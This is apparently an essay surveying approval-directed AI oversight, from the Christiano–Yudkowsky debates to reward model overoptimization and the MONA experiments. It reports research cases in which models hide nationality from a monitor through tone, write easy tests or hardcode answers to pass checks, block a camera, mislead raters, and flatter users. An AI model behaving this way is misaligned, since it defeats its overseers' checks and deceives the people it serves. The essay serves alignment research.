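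His weak claim is that only an inaccurate prediction can cause a disaster the genie would have avoided. If every prediction is accurate, the pseudo-genie acts on the same response as the genie at the first consultation, so it does the same thing and reaches the same second consultation, and so on until the job is finished. Any disaster it causes, the genie would have caused too.

Most of Yudkowsky's provisos concern ways the two machines might stop being comparable. For example, the pseudo-genie might ask people different questions, or gain new opportunities to steer them towards particular answers. Christiano admitted that even the best possible predictor can't always be accurate, so the relevance of the weak claim isn't obvious. He hoped that very powerful systems would be accurate in the situations that actually arise.

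According to the strong claim, only an obviously bad prediction would cause a new catastrophe if the overseer is sensible. The predictor could then be much less accurate, because any number of minor errors would be tolerable.

The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak claim. After the first minor error the two machines are in different situations, so the step-by-step argument no longer applies. The strong claim requires the further assumption that orders slightly different from the overseer's own lead only to situations from which things can still go well. Christiano also set aside one exception, in which an AI comes to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person, and so predicts bizarre orders.

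### Harmless mistakes

Christiano expected plenty of prediction errors, but he thought that the resulting failures "don't look malignant". He worried about a catastrophe in which a machine intelligently pursues alien goals, and he asked why misjudging a person would lead to that. For a while, a machine that misjudges its overseer will do things that aren't quite what she wants. He thought this was regrettable, but the same kind of problem as any other mistake at work.

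He gave the example of his own death, expecting the pseudo-genie not to predict any instruction that would foreseeably kill him, except in special cases such as one where he could agree to it beforehand. The machine wouldn't need a subtle definition of dying to get this right. He then asked whether "losing effective control of the machines that I've built" was so much subtler than dying that a predictor would miss it.

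In an essay on Arbital about this family of agents, Christiano compared the possible interpretations of what people want to a landscape with a "massive crater". The correct interpretation is at the centre, surrounded by many others that are good enough. A system with any of these will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate her, and her answers will gradually correct its remaining errors. The builders only have to give the system an interpretation somewhere in the crater, and he thought that "the vaguest understanding of humans" was enough to see that people don't want their machines to kill them.

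This argument is convincing for errors the overseer will notice and can reverse. If the system orders the wrong paint, she complains and it orders another. But in a counterfactual loop she sees hardly any of the decisions, and she can't reverse some of them. Someone with a vague understanding of people would know that murder is wrong, but might not see what is wrong with the plan to lower a hospital's reported infections by testing fewer patients. That plan could run for years before anyone objected.

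Yudkowsky disagreed even about the example. When Christiano asked whether he really thought the pseudo-genie would predict orders that led to Christiano's death, he answered "Yes!" He thought early genies could make errors unlike any that a sophisticated person would make. If later ones killed people, he doubted that a prediction error would be the cause. (The next section discusses his worry about systems that search for actions people would approve by mistake.) He said that a design that never kills anyone unless it gets a fact wrong would be a full solution in principle to the problem of safe AI, and he didn't think Christiano had presented one.

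Christiano also suggested a more modest use of prediction: a *classifier*, a program that sorts things into categories, could flag any instruction that the overseer has at least a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. He thought it would identify most of the instructions she would actually object to.

Suppose that the overseer would object to 100 plans out of 100,000, and that a crude filter flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The filter sends her 5,090 plans, nearly all of them harmless, and lets five bad ones through. This removes 95% of the danger with about 5% of the work of reviewing everything, though five serious errors are far too many under the coverage standard. Christiano warned that optimising the plans to pass the filter might go wrong.

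### Errors that add up

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano had different instincts about small faults, though he acknowledged that he might be caricaturing Christiano. He compared building a safe AI to building a space shuttle, which can explode because one rubber seal is at the wrong temperature.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person must check a genie's orders from ten different angles. Suppose she has a 30% chance of spotting a particular flaw on each check. She will most likely miss it on any given check, so a predictor that always gives the most likely answer predicts ten misses. But if the checks are independent, the real person has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of spotting the flaw at least once. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because someone who misses a flaw from one angle will probably miss it from the others, and then the genie fails even with the real person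 checking.

He was more worried about the important remarks that a person makes in about one in 100 rounds of orders, because a predictor that always gives the most likely answer never makes them.

*Sampling* repairs this. The predictor draws each answer at random, using the probabilities it has estimated, instead of always giving the likeliest one:

| Who or what answers | Matches the overseer on a single round | Remark appears at least once in 100 rounds |
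|---|---|---|
| The overseer, asked a second time | 98% | 63% |
| Predictor that gives the likeliest answer | 99% | 0% |
| Predictor that samples, with the correct estimate of 1% | 98% | 63% |
| Predictor that samples, with an estimate of 0.1% | 98.9% | 10% |

Builders who compared these predictors one question at a time would choose the one that never makes the remark. The last row shows that sampling helps only if the estimates are good, and an estimate of 0.1% is hard to tell from one of 1% without hundreds of answers.

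The table also treats the rounds as independent. A real overseer remembers what she has let pass and may grow more uneasy. To reproduce this, the predictor has to treat its earlier sampled answers as things she has already said. If the rounds really were independent, the remark would also be missing from 37% of real conversations. If its absence is catastrophic, the original genie was never safe. The objection is therefore strongest when a real person would almost certainly speak up eventually.

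Sampling has its own danger because it reproduces rare answers of every kind. Suppose that on each decision the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a disastrous order the overseer would never give. Over a million decisions, sampling has a 63% chance of producing that order at least once. A sensible system would stop and ask when it samples an unlikely objection, but wouldn't treat an unlikely approval as permission.

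*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a more systematic version. An imitator learning from a demonstrator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, picks actions with those reduced probabilities, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model of the overseer gives her a 95% chance of approving a plan and another gives her 70%. The system uses the lower figure for each answer, so it approves with probability 70%, rejects with probability 5% and asks her with the remaining 25%. It asks less as evidence accumulates and the plausible models come to agree.

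The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is also an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting. This holds even if the imitator starts out knowing nothing and the world never resets after a mistake, so it directly addresses accumulated error, at least in theory. The imitator can only weigh the models available to it, so the guarantee presumably needs one of them to describe the demonstrator correctly. The guarantee also covers only events that would have been unlikely with her in charge, so the imitator may still repeat her faults.

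### When to ask

Let p be the chance that a prediction is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking the overseer. Acting on the prediction loses pL on average and asking costs c, so the system should ask when

pL > c

Suppose acting on a wrong prediction does 1,000 units of harm and asking the overseer does 5. If the chance of error is 2%, acting does 20 units of harm on average, so the system should ask. If the chance is 0.2%, acting does 2 units on average, so the system should act. The two options are equally good when the chance of error is 0.5%.

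With this rule, a less accurate predictor can be better. Suppose one predictor is right about 99% of questions but can't identify which ones it will get wrong. It has to treat every question as having a 1% chance of error, so it always asks the overseer, at a loss of 5 each time. Another predictor has a 0.1% chance of error on 85% of questions and a 50% chance on the rest, but it can distinguish the two groups. It would be right only 92% of the time if it had to answer everything. When it can ask, it asks only about the second group, and its average loss is 1.6 per question.

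L also depends on which mistake the system makes. If it wrongly predicts a rejection, the overseer loses only the benefit of the plan, which might be 10. The system should then refuse without asking unless its chance of being wrong is above 50%. It should approve the same plan without asking only if its chance of being right is above 99.5%. A mistaken refusal usually does little harm, which supports Christiano's view that a weak predictor can avoid most disasters. The harm is much greater if a patient needs treatment in the next ten minutes.

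### Whether the probabilities are trustworthy

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the predictor estimates 0.2% when p is really 2%, the system acts and loses 20 on average, when asking would have lost only 5. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because the system loses 5 by asking when acting would have lost 2 on average.

Good calibration on average isn't enough. Suppose a predictor estimates a 0.2% chance of error on each of 10,000 questions, acts on all its predictions without asking the overseer, and gets 20 wrong. Its calibration is perfect overall, but if all 20 errors are among 200 unusual questions, its error rate on those is 10%.

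Builders can check moderate estimates of the error rate. If 150 randomly chosen predictions are all correct, builders can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. At three hours per answer, this takes the overseer 450 hours. If the possible loss is a million instead of 1,000, the system should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.0005%. Checking an error rate that low takes about 600,000 predictions, all correct, or 900 working years of the overseer's time. As the stakes rise, the rule depends on smaller probabilities, which are harder to check.

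The recent evidence on language models is mixed, and none of it comes from decisions like these. Claude was well calibrated on survey answers in Park's 2026 tests, which is encouraging, but being right 70% of the time on estimates of 70% is little evidence that estimates of 99.5% are accurate. The twins in Zhang and Ma's 2026 tests hardly ever refused the risky vaccine. A system that used the share of refusals from most of those models as a probability would underestimate the chance of refusal by a factor of five to 200, so it would rarely ask.

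### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to be pessimistic about acting alone. It studies a learner that can ask a mentor for help and whose score in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these scores, so a learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

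They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family that a machine could learn where mistakes are harmless, their algorithm can also learn it where mistakes are catastrophic. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero, and so does its *regret*, a standard measure of how far a learner falls short.

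*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) includes a rule of this kind that doesn't depend on the system's estimate of its own chance of error. The system works out what it would do if catastrophe were impossible, then looks for the most similar recorded situation that goes with the same action. If the two situations are close enough, it acts, and otherwise it asks. For T decisions in situations described by n features, the largest distance that counts as close is

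ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

For a million decisions, ε is 0.001 with one feature and 0.1 with five. If each of the n features runs from 0 to 1, the system may have to ask questions in roughly (1/ε)ⁿ regions before every situation is familiar. That is 1,000 questions with one feature, 10,000 with two and 100,000 with five. An overseer's decisions probably depend on many more than five features, so the share of decisions that need a question could fall very slowly.

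A distance rule also needs a measure of distance that captures what she cares about. Buying a fish farm may closely resemble hundreds of purchases she approved in every feature except the one that would make her refuse. In Yudkowsky's example, the tenth barrel looks just like the other nine from the outside.

### The burrito

Yudkowsky's burrito-making genie has less to predict because it limits its side effects and reports the large ones. It will sometimes avoid effects that nobody would have minded, and ask for checks that nobody needed. Yudkowsky accepted these unnecessary precautions because he didn't want to rely on a prediction so good that checking it is pointless. He warned that low impact is also hard to define, since a system using a naive definition might rearrange the whole universe to minimise its "impact". But he thought it more likely than not that a system trusted to predict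 harm without checks would be much harder to build.

Christiano doubted that the genie avoids prediction. He didn't see how a machine could carry out instructions well without being able to predict its user about as well as his own agents must. He also saw little hope of defining "do no harm" without predicting what the user would describe as harm. Making a burrito uses up the last tortilla and also moves air molecules. The genie needs some idea of what people care about in order to report the tortilla but not the molecules.

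The burrito genie may still need only a crude sense of what matters to the user, as long as it foresees the effects of its actions and leans towards reporting too much, and the reports are few enough to read. If it reports the dirty pan too, the user wastes only a few seconds. The genie is therefore more a very cautious way of using a weak predictor than an alternative to one.

Christiano preferred to let the system learn this caution. In another exchange on Arbital, he imagined a user who says "paint all the cars pink" but would reject any plan with huge side effects. The agent would learn to avoid such plans. He pointed out that hand-written solutions have a poor record in AI compared with learned ones. Yudkowsky thought people might die if they relied on a system whose workings they didn't understand, but he wasn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

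Christiano (2016) returned to the burrito example in March of that year, this time to consider how to keep botulinum toxin out of the burrito. He distinguished two ways for an AI to learn what a safe burrito is. The AI could generalise cautiously from examples of good burritos, which he thought was hopeless. Alternatively, the builders could have a judge, a process that can determine whether something is a burrito when given enough time. The AI would then only have to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdict.

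Christiano thinks the judge would need to be only modestly more capable than the burrito maker. If the judge examines 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each as the maker does and still use only half as much in total.

Yudkowsky had the opposite intuition. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler to him than defining an ideal test, which might have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He asked whether the judge was supposed to be a machine that nobody could tamper with, and what would happen with poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano agreed that just asking the judge wouldn't work. He expected that some strategy would let her win, but said that finding it was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

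### Crude formulas

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that crude models of people can be surprisingly useful. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) mentions research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear formulas made better clinical judgements than experts. Such a formula adds up a few facts about a case, each multiplied by a weight.

Some of these formulas get their weights from the expert's own past judgements and can still outperform the expert. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with psychologists' diagnoses. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth analysed when it is better to replace judges with such formulas.

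A computer that copies a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Cunningham explains that people's answers are noisy, and that a computer which consistently gives the average answer makes smaller errors. Suppose half of the variation in a doctor's ratings comes from a stable rule and half from mood, tiredness and luck. If the stable rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the patients' true condition, so does a formula that recovers the rule, but the doctor's actual ratings have a correlation of only 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5).

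This formula judges patients better than the doctor does, but its correlation with her actual ratings is at most 0.71 because it can't predict the noise in them. Cunningham points out that when people's own judgement defines the right answer, a computer can beat them only in a weak sense, for instance by being more consistent. One of his examples is content moderation, where the standard may be the reflective judgement of a senior employee. An overseer's considered judgement is the same kind of standard.

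The result could still help a predictor, because some of the noise in the overseer's quick answers might disappear when she has three hours to think. A formula fitted to many of her quick answers could then be closer to her considered judgement than any one quick answer is. But the formula can't remove a mistake she makes every time she is in a hurry. If she always overlooks delivery dates when she has 30 seconds, the formula will give them no weight either. A formula that contains only price, quality and delivery time also can't account for the news that the factory burned down last night.

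Predicting a patient's wishes is closer to predicting the overseer's judgements, because the patient's own choice is the right answer. Shalowitz and colleagues' crude rule predicted those choices as well as relatives did. Bioethicists have proposed a more refined version, a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's choice statistically from facts such as age and sex.

A crude rule like this can also help a doctor decide when to ask for more evidence. If the rule and the relative were each right 78% of the time and made their errors independently, they would agree about 66% of the time and be right in 93% of those cases. When they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right, so the doctor would have good reason to look for better evidence. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both tend to go wrong about patients who want something unusual. Their agreement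 is least reassuring for those patients, who can no longer say what they want.

### An imagined Hugh

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives an everyday example of a rough model of another person improving someone's behaviour. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and would get Hugh's approval if the trick worked. But while Alex is considering the trick, the Hugh he imagines is already appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to Alex and he will probably drop it.

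Alex's model of Hugh doesn't have to be accurate. Byrnes observes that Alex's beliefs about Hugh's values are what matter, and that the admired person could as well be Jesus or a cartoon character. Alex can be honest with an inaccurate model, but an overseer needs the system to follow her actual views. One commenter asked how anyone would correct imagined approval that had drifted away from what is good. In a counterfactual loop, the overseer's occasional real answers would provide some correction.

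The example illustrates a distinction that Byrnes takes from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An AI that tries to get a high rating from a person has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. If it instead evaluates each plan by her present opinion of it, a plan to brainwash her scores badly. So the predictor has to estimate what she thinks of the plan now, not how pleased she will be after the AI carries it out. A very weak predictor would be enough for plans as blatant as this one.

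Byrnes sees a harder problem with plans that the overseer can't understand. An AI inventing nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The overseer has no useful opinion about this, so neither modeling her nor asking her helps.

Christiano's essay on act-based agents gives a partial answer. The overseer can use other AI systems to help her, and she only has to stay "within striking distance" of the system she oversees. He thought it would be fine if she needed a few days to evaluate a decision the system made in seconds. Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's methods for this would work. A commenter on his post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer can follow, since it must have built its new concepts out of simpler ones. If she still couldn't follow an explanation, she could reject the plan.

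Byrnes sees people like Alex as a sign that this kind of motivation is compatible with powerful general intelligence, but he says he doesn't know whether it leads to a way of building safe AI. Even for Alex, the imagined Hugh's disapproval is only one consideration, and Alex may go ahead with the trick if he wants something else badly enough.

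## Choosing actions by predicted approval

The rough predictors in the last section mostly checked plans that someone else had proposed. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, uses his predictor to compare every action open to him and takes the one with the highest score. He is therefore especially likely to take an action that the predictor overrates. The predictor can be badly wrong about that action even if it is accurate about nearly all the others he considers.

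### The error in the winning score

Suppose Arthur compares 1,000 actions whose true merit is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's score for each action is its merit plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6. Because merit and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the winning action's true merit averages about 2.3.

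| Actions compared | Winner's score | Winner's true merit | Merit of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. Tests on randomly selected actions won't reveal the problem, because the errors average zero over all 1,000. Builders would have to ask the overseer about the actions Arthur picks.

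A predictor that accounts for the size of its errors could halve every score, which would make the winner's score accurate on average. The ranking would stay the same, so Arthur would take the same action. If some scores are less certain than others, the predictor should shrink those more, and this can change which action wins.

In this example, more search always helps, even though the scores become more and more inflated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error does no harm if it is the same for every action, because it doesn't affect the ranking.

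### Rare actions with large errors

Search can do damage when the predictor is most wrong about unusual actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system proposes output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The predictor gives 40% of its weight to an irrelevant feature on which C does extremely well, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, ranking C highest.

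This predictor would do well in an ordinary test. If the system proposes two different outputs at random, the predictor ranks them correctly 92% of the time. But the more proposals the system compares, the more likely it is to come across C:

| Proposals compared | Average score of the winner | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
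| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A little search helps because it usually finds A. Searching much more gives worse results than not searching at all, even though the score keeps rising slightly throughout.

### Measurements with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its scores as the true quality of a reply. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two replies the gold model would prefer.

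They then searched for replies that the smaller models scored highly. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes high-scoring replies more likely. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's replies have moved from where they started. The gold score R approximately followed

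R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how much search helps at first, and β how quickly errors offset that gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (made-up values), the gold score would peak at about 1,400 replies, and the gain would be gone at around 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

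Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which is discouraging for an overseer who can answer only 100 questions.

Collecting new answers helps as the search moves into unfamiliar territory. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining. It mentions research in which reward models that reasoned before giving a score did better on test questions than models that gave only an answer. That advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained a language model to score well on them,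 so better accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee better results under search.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true merit changes direction at most once as search increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for stopping at the peak needs some true ratings, which the overseer still has to supply.

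In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much data it takes to support more search. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that search could reach grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their simplified theory, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the upper limit only from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations above average, even if every option in the comparisons is available each time. The theory also implies that the number of options a system searches through should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. They haven't yet tested these predictions on people's preferences.

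Accuracy can fall steeply while reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a model trained in legal reasoning through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

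One remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests this with best-of-n on school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. It kept rising when the system marked down answers unlike its reward model's usual inputs. Like the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, this works only if the system's measure of unfamiliarity detects the differences that matter.

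### When the overseer would be wrong

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their results leave out another problem, in which people choose something that only appears to be what they want.

Better prediction doesn't eliminate this problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect, but the overseer's considered ratings equal merit plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the highest-scoring of 1,000 actions has a score of 4.6 on average, but half of that is now the overseer's error. If she and the predictor both make independent errors of this size, the top action has an average score of 5.6 and an average merit of only 1.9. Perfecting the predictor would raise that merit to 2.3, and any further improvement would have to come from better judgement by the overseer.

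Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he said that an approval-directed system could kill its user even if its predictions were all correct. He expected it to search until it found a proposal that Christiano really would approve, because "you'd approve something extreme by mistake". He also expected that Christiano would add a detail to prevent this, and that the two would go back and forth without agreeing.

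An overseer who knows all the facts can also cause bad decisions by using the rating scale poorly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has a predicted approval of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Hugh could avoid this by giving an unnecessary detour a rating such as 0.995 and reserving 0 for disasters. Arthur would then take the detour.

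### The human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines a case in which people are wrong because their evidence is misleading. An AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI has the information to work out what happened, but the people still see a diamond.

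The builders want to train part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can train it only on cases where they know the answer. That part might learn to report what the AI has worked out, or it might become a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. The two would give the same answers in every case the builders can check, so the builders can't use the training data to tell which one they have. Their answers differ once the picture is in place.

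A predictor of the overseer's approval is a human simulator by design. If Hugh would approve after seeing the picture, predicted approval is high, and a system that searches for approval may find it easier to arrange the picture than to secure the vault. More time to think helps Hugh only if he would use it to check something that nobody has tampered with. Builders could train the predictor to estimate what Hugh would say if he had all of the AI's information. But someone would then have to get that information out of the AI truthfully and in terms that Hugh can understand, which is the problem the 2021 report addresses.

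### Changing the overseer's mind

Arthur might also influence Hugh's judgement. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter imagined an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values and make him give Arthur full approval. Suppose that before hearing the argument, Hugh would rate showing it to him at 0 and doing nothing at 0.9. After hearing it, he would rate showing it at 1 and doing nothing at 0. An agent that maximizes the rating it actually receives would get 0.9 for doing nothing and 1 for showing Hugh the argument, so it shows him the argument.

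Christiano answered that Arthur wouldn't count a change in Hugh's standards as a benefit of the action. Arthur starts with a probability p that Hugh will be a convert when he gives the ratings. Doing nothing has a predicted approval of 0.9(1 − p) and showing the argument has p, so Arthur shows it only if p is above 47%. But p depends on what Arthur expects to do, so a belief that he will convert Hugh could be self-fulfilling.

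Christiano therefore relied more on two other protections. Builders can limit Arthur to actions too small for any one of them to amount to a takeover, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if Arthur didn't take it.

### Sycophancy

Language models already exploit a mild version of this weakness through *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models trained on people's choices sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user to a correct one.

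On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

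A thumbs-up is a first reaction, so this failure doesn't show that people's considered judgements would reward flattery. Many users might have disliked the same replies after an hour's thought. But a few minutes of checking doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but not more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a text and by 18% on programming problems.

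People may also keep trusting a flatterer when the subject matters to them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly. A predictor trained on these ratings would correctly predict approval for flattery.

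### Predicting instructions instead of searching

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the pseudo-genie follows predicted instructions and doesn't search for whatever will get past its predictor. His proposed classifier for objectionable instructions then only has to catch the occasional bad instruction among those a person might plausibly give. He thought optimising plans to get past the classifier "should never ever happen".

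The crude filter in the last section let through only 5% of the bad plans. But if a system can rewrite a bad plan up to 100 times, and each version has an independent 5% chance of passing such a filter, it will get a version through 99.4% of the time.

Predicting instructions limits the system to actions the overseer would have thought of. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with A, B and C, the top-scoring half of proposals consists of all the Cs and nearly all the As. A random choice from that half has an average acceptability of 0.88, while always choosing the highest score eventually gives 0.40.

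The distinction is less clear when the imagined overseer has powerful assistants. Her instructions may then come from a search through millions of plans for one that impresses her, and an accurate predictor would reproduce whatever that search found.

### Approving the reasoning

Christiano accepted that Arthur might find and exploit mistakes in Hugh's ratings. He proposed that Arthur also use predicted approval to choose his internal steps, such as which calculation to do next and which idea to explore. Looking for an action that Hugh would misjudge is itself a step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of it. If Arthur runs the hospital from the earlier example, he would never reach the plan to test fewer patients, because Hugh would object as soon as Arthur began looking for ways to lower the figures without preventing infections.

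Predicting Hugh's approval takes steps of its own, and Arthur can't seek approval for every one of them. Christiano answered that the lowest levels can run on ordinary code and simple rules, which builders choose because they tend to produce behaviour that Hugh approves of. He worried more that approved steps might not add up to behaviour that Hugh approves of as a whole. He thought building a system from approved steps might be more fragile than building one with a large goal out of parts with smaller goals.

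This idea is also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody chooses the network's internal steps one by one. Many language models write out some of their reasoning, which an overseer or a predictor could rate. But a model may learn to produce reasoning that gets good ratings but hides what determines its decision.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues produced this behaviour at Google DeepMind and tested a way to prevent it. A language model read loan applications. The applicant's nationality always determined the right decision, and cash flow indicated it 70% of the time. The model first had to summarise each application without giving the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary.

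With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it called for careful consideration of the same income and expenses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the sum of that step's reward and all later ones:

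r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

The first step therefore gets credit for making a high reward possible at the second. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward plus an approval score:

r₁ + approval₁

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which she makes without seeing what happens next. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to her. The researchers describe this as a version of Christiano's approval-directed agent that they could test.

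With MONA, the loan model scored about 70%, the most it could get without using nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected its decisions. Both methods used the same rewards and monitor, so the improvement came from preventing the second reward from shaping the summary.

In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower reward in training but did better on tests it hadn't written. The last experiment used a simple simulated grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole for a reward of 1. The task ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both into the hole, while the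 MONA agent pushed in only one.

The method depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval score. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model later made. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. It is therefore safer here to predict what the overseer would think of a step than to predict more accurately how well the step will score.

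MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn approval in a single step. The system still has an incentive to convince the overseer that its current action will turn out well. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their programming model sometimes cheated within one step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. They argue that tricks like this are easier to detect and usually less dangerous than multi-step plans. Builders then have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

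The restriction also rules out good plans that the overseer wouldn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems because they thought builders could still detect and correct most cheating. They expected this to become harder as systems improve.

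A commenter on the post asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judges but don't work. One of the researchers replied that a weak system would occasionally click the wrong link and that the overseer would correct it at the next step. According to the post, there is no guarantee for more capable systems, because each step on the way to a disaster might be the one that looks best to the overseer at the time.
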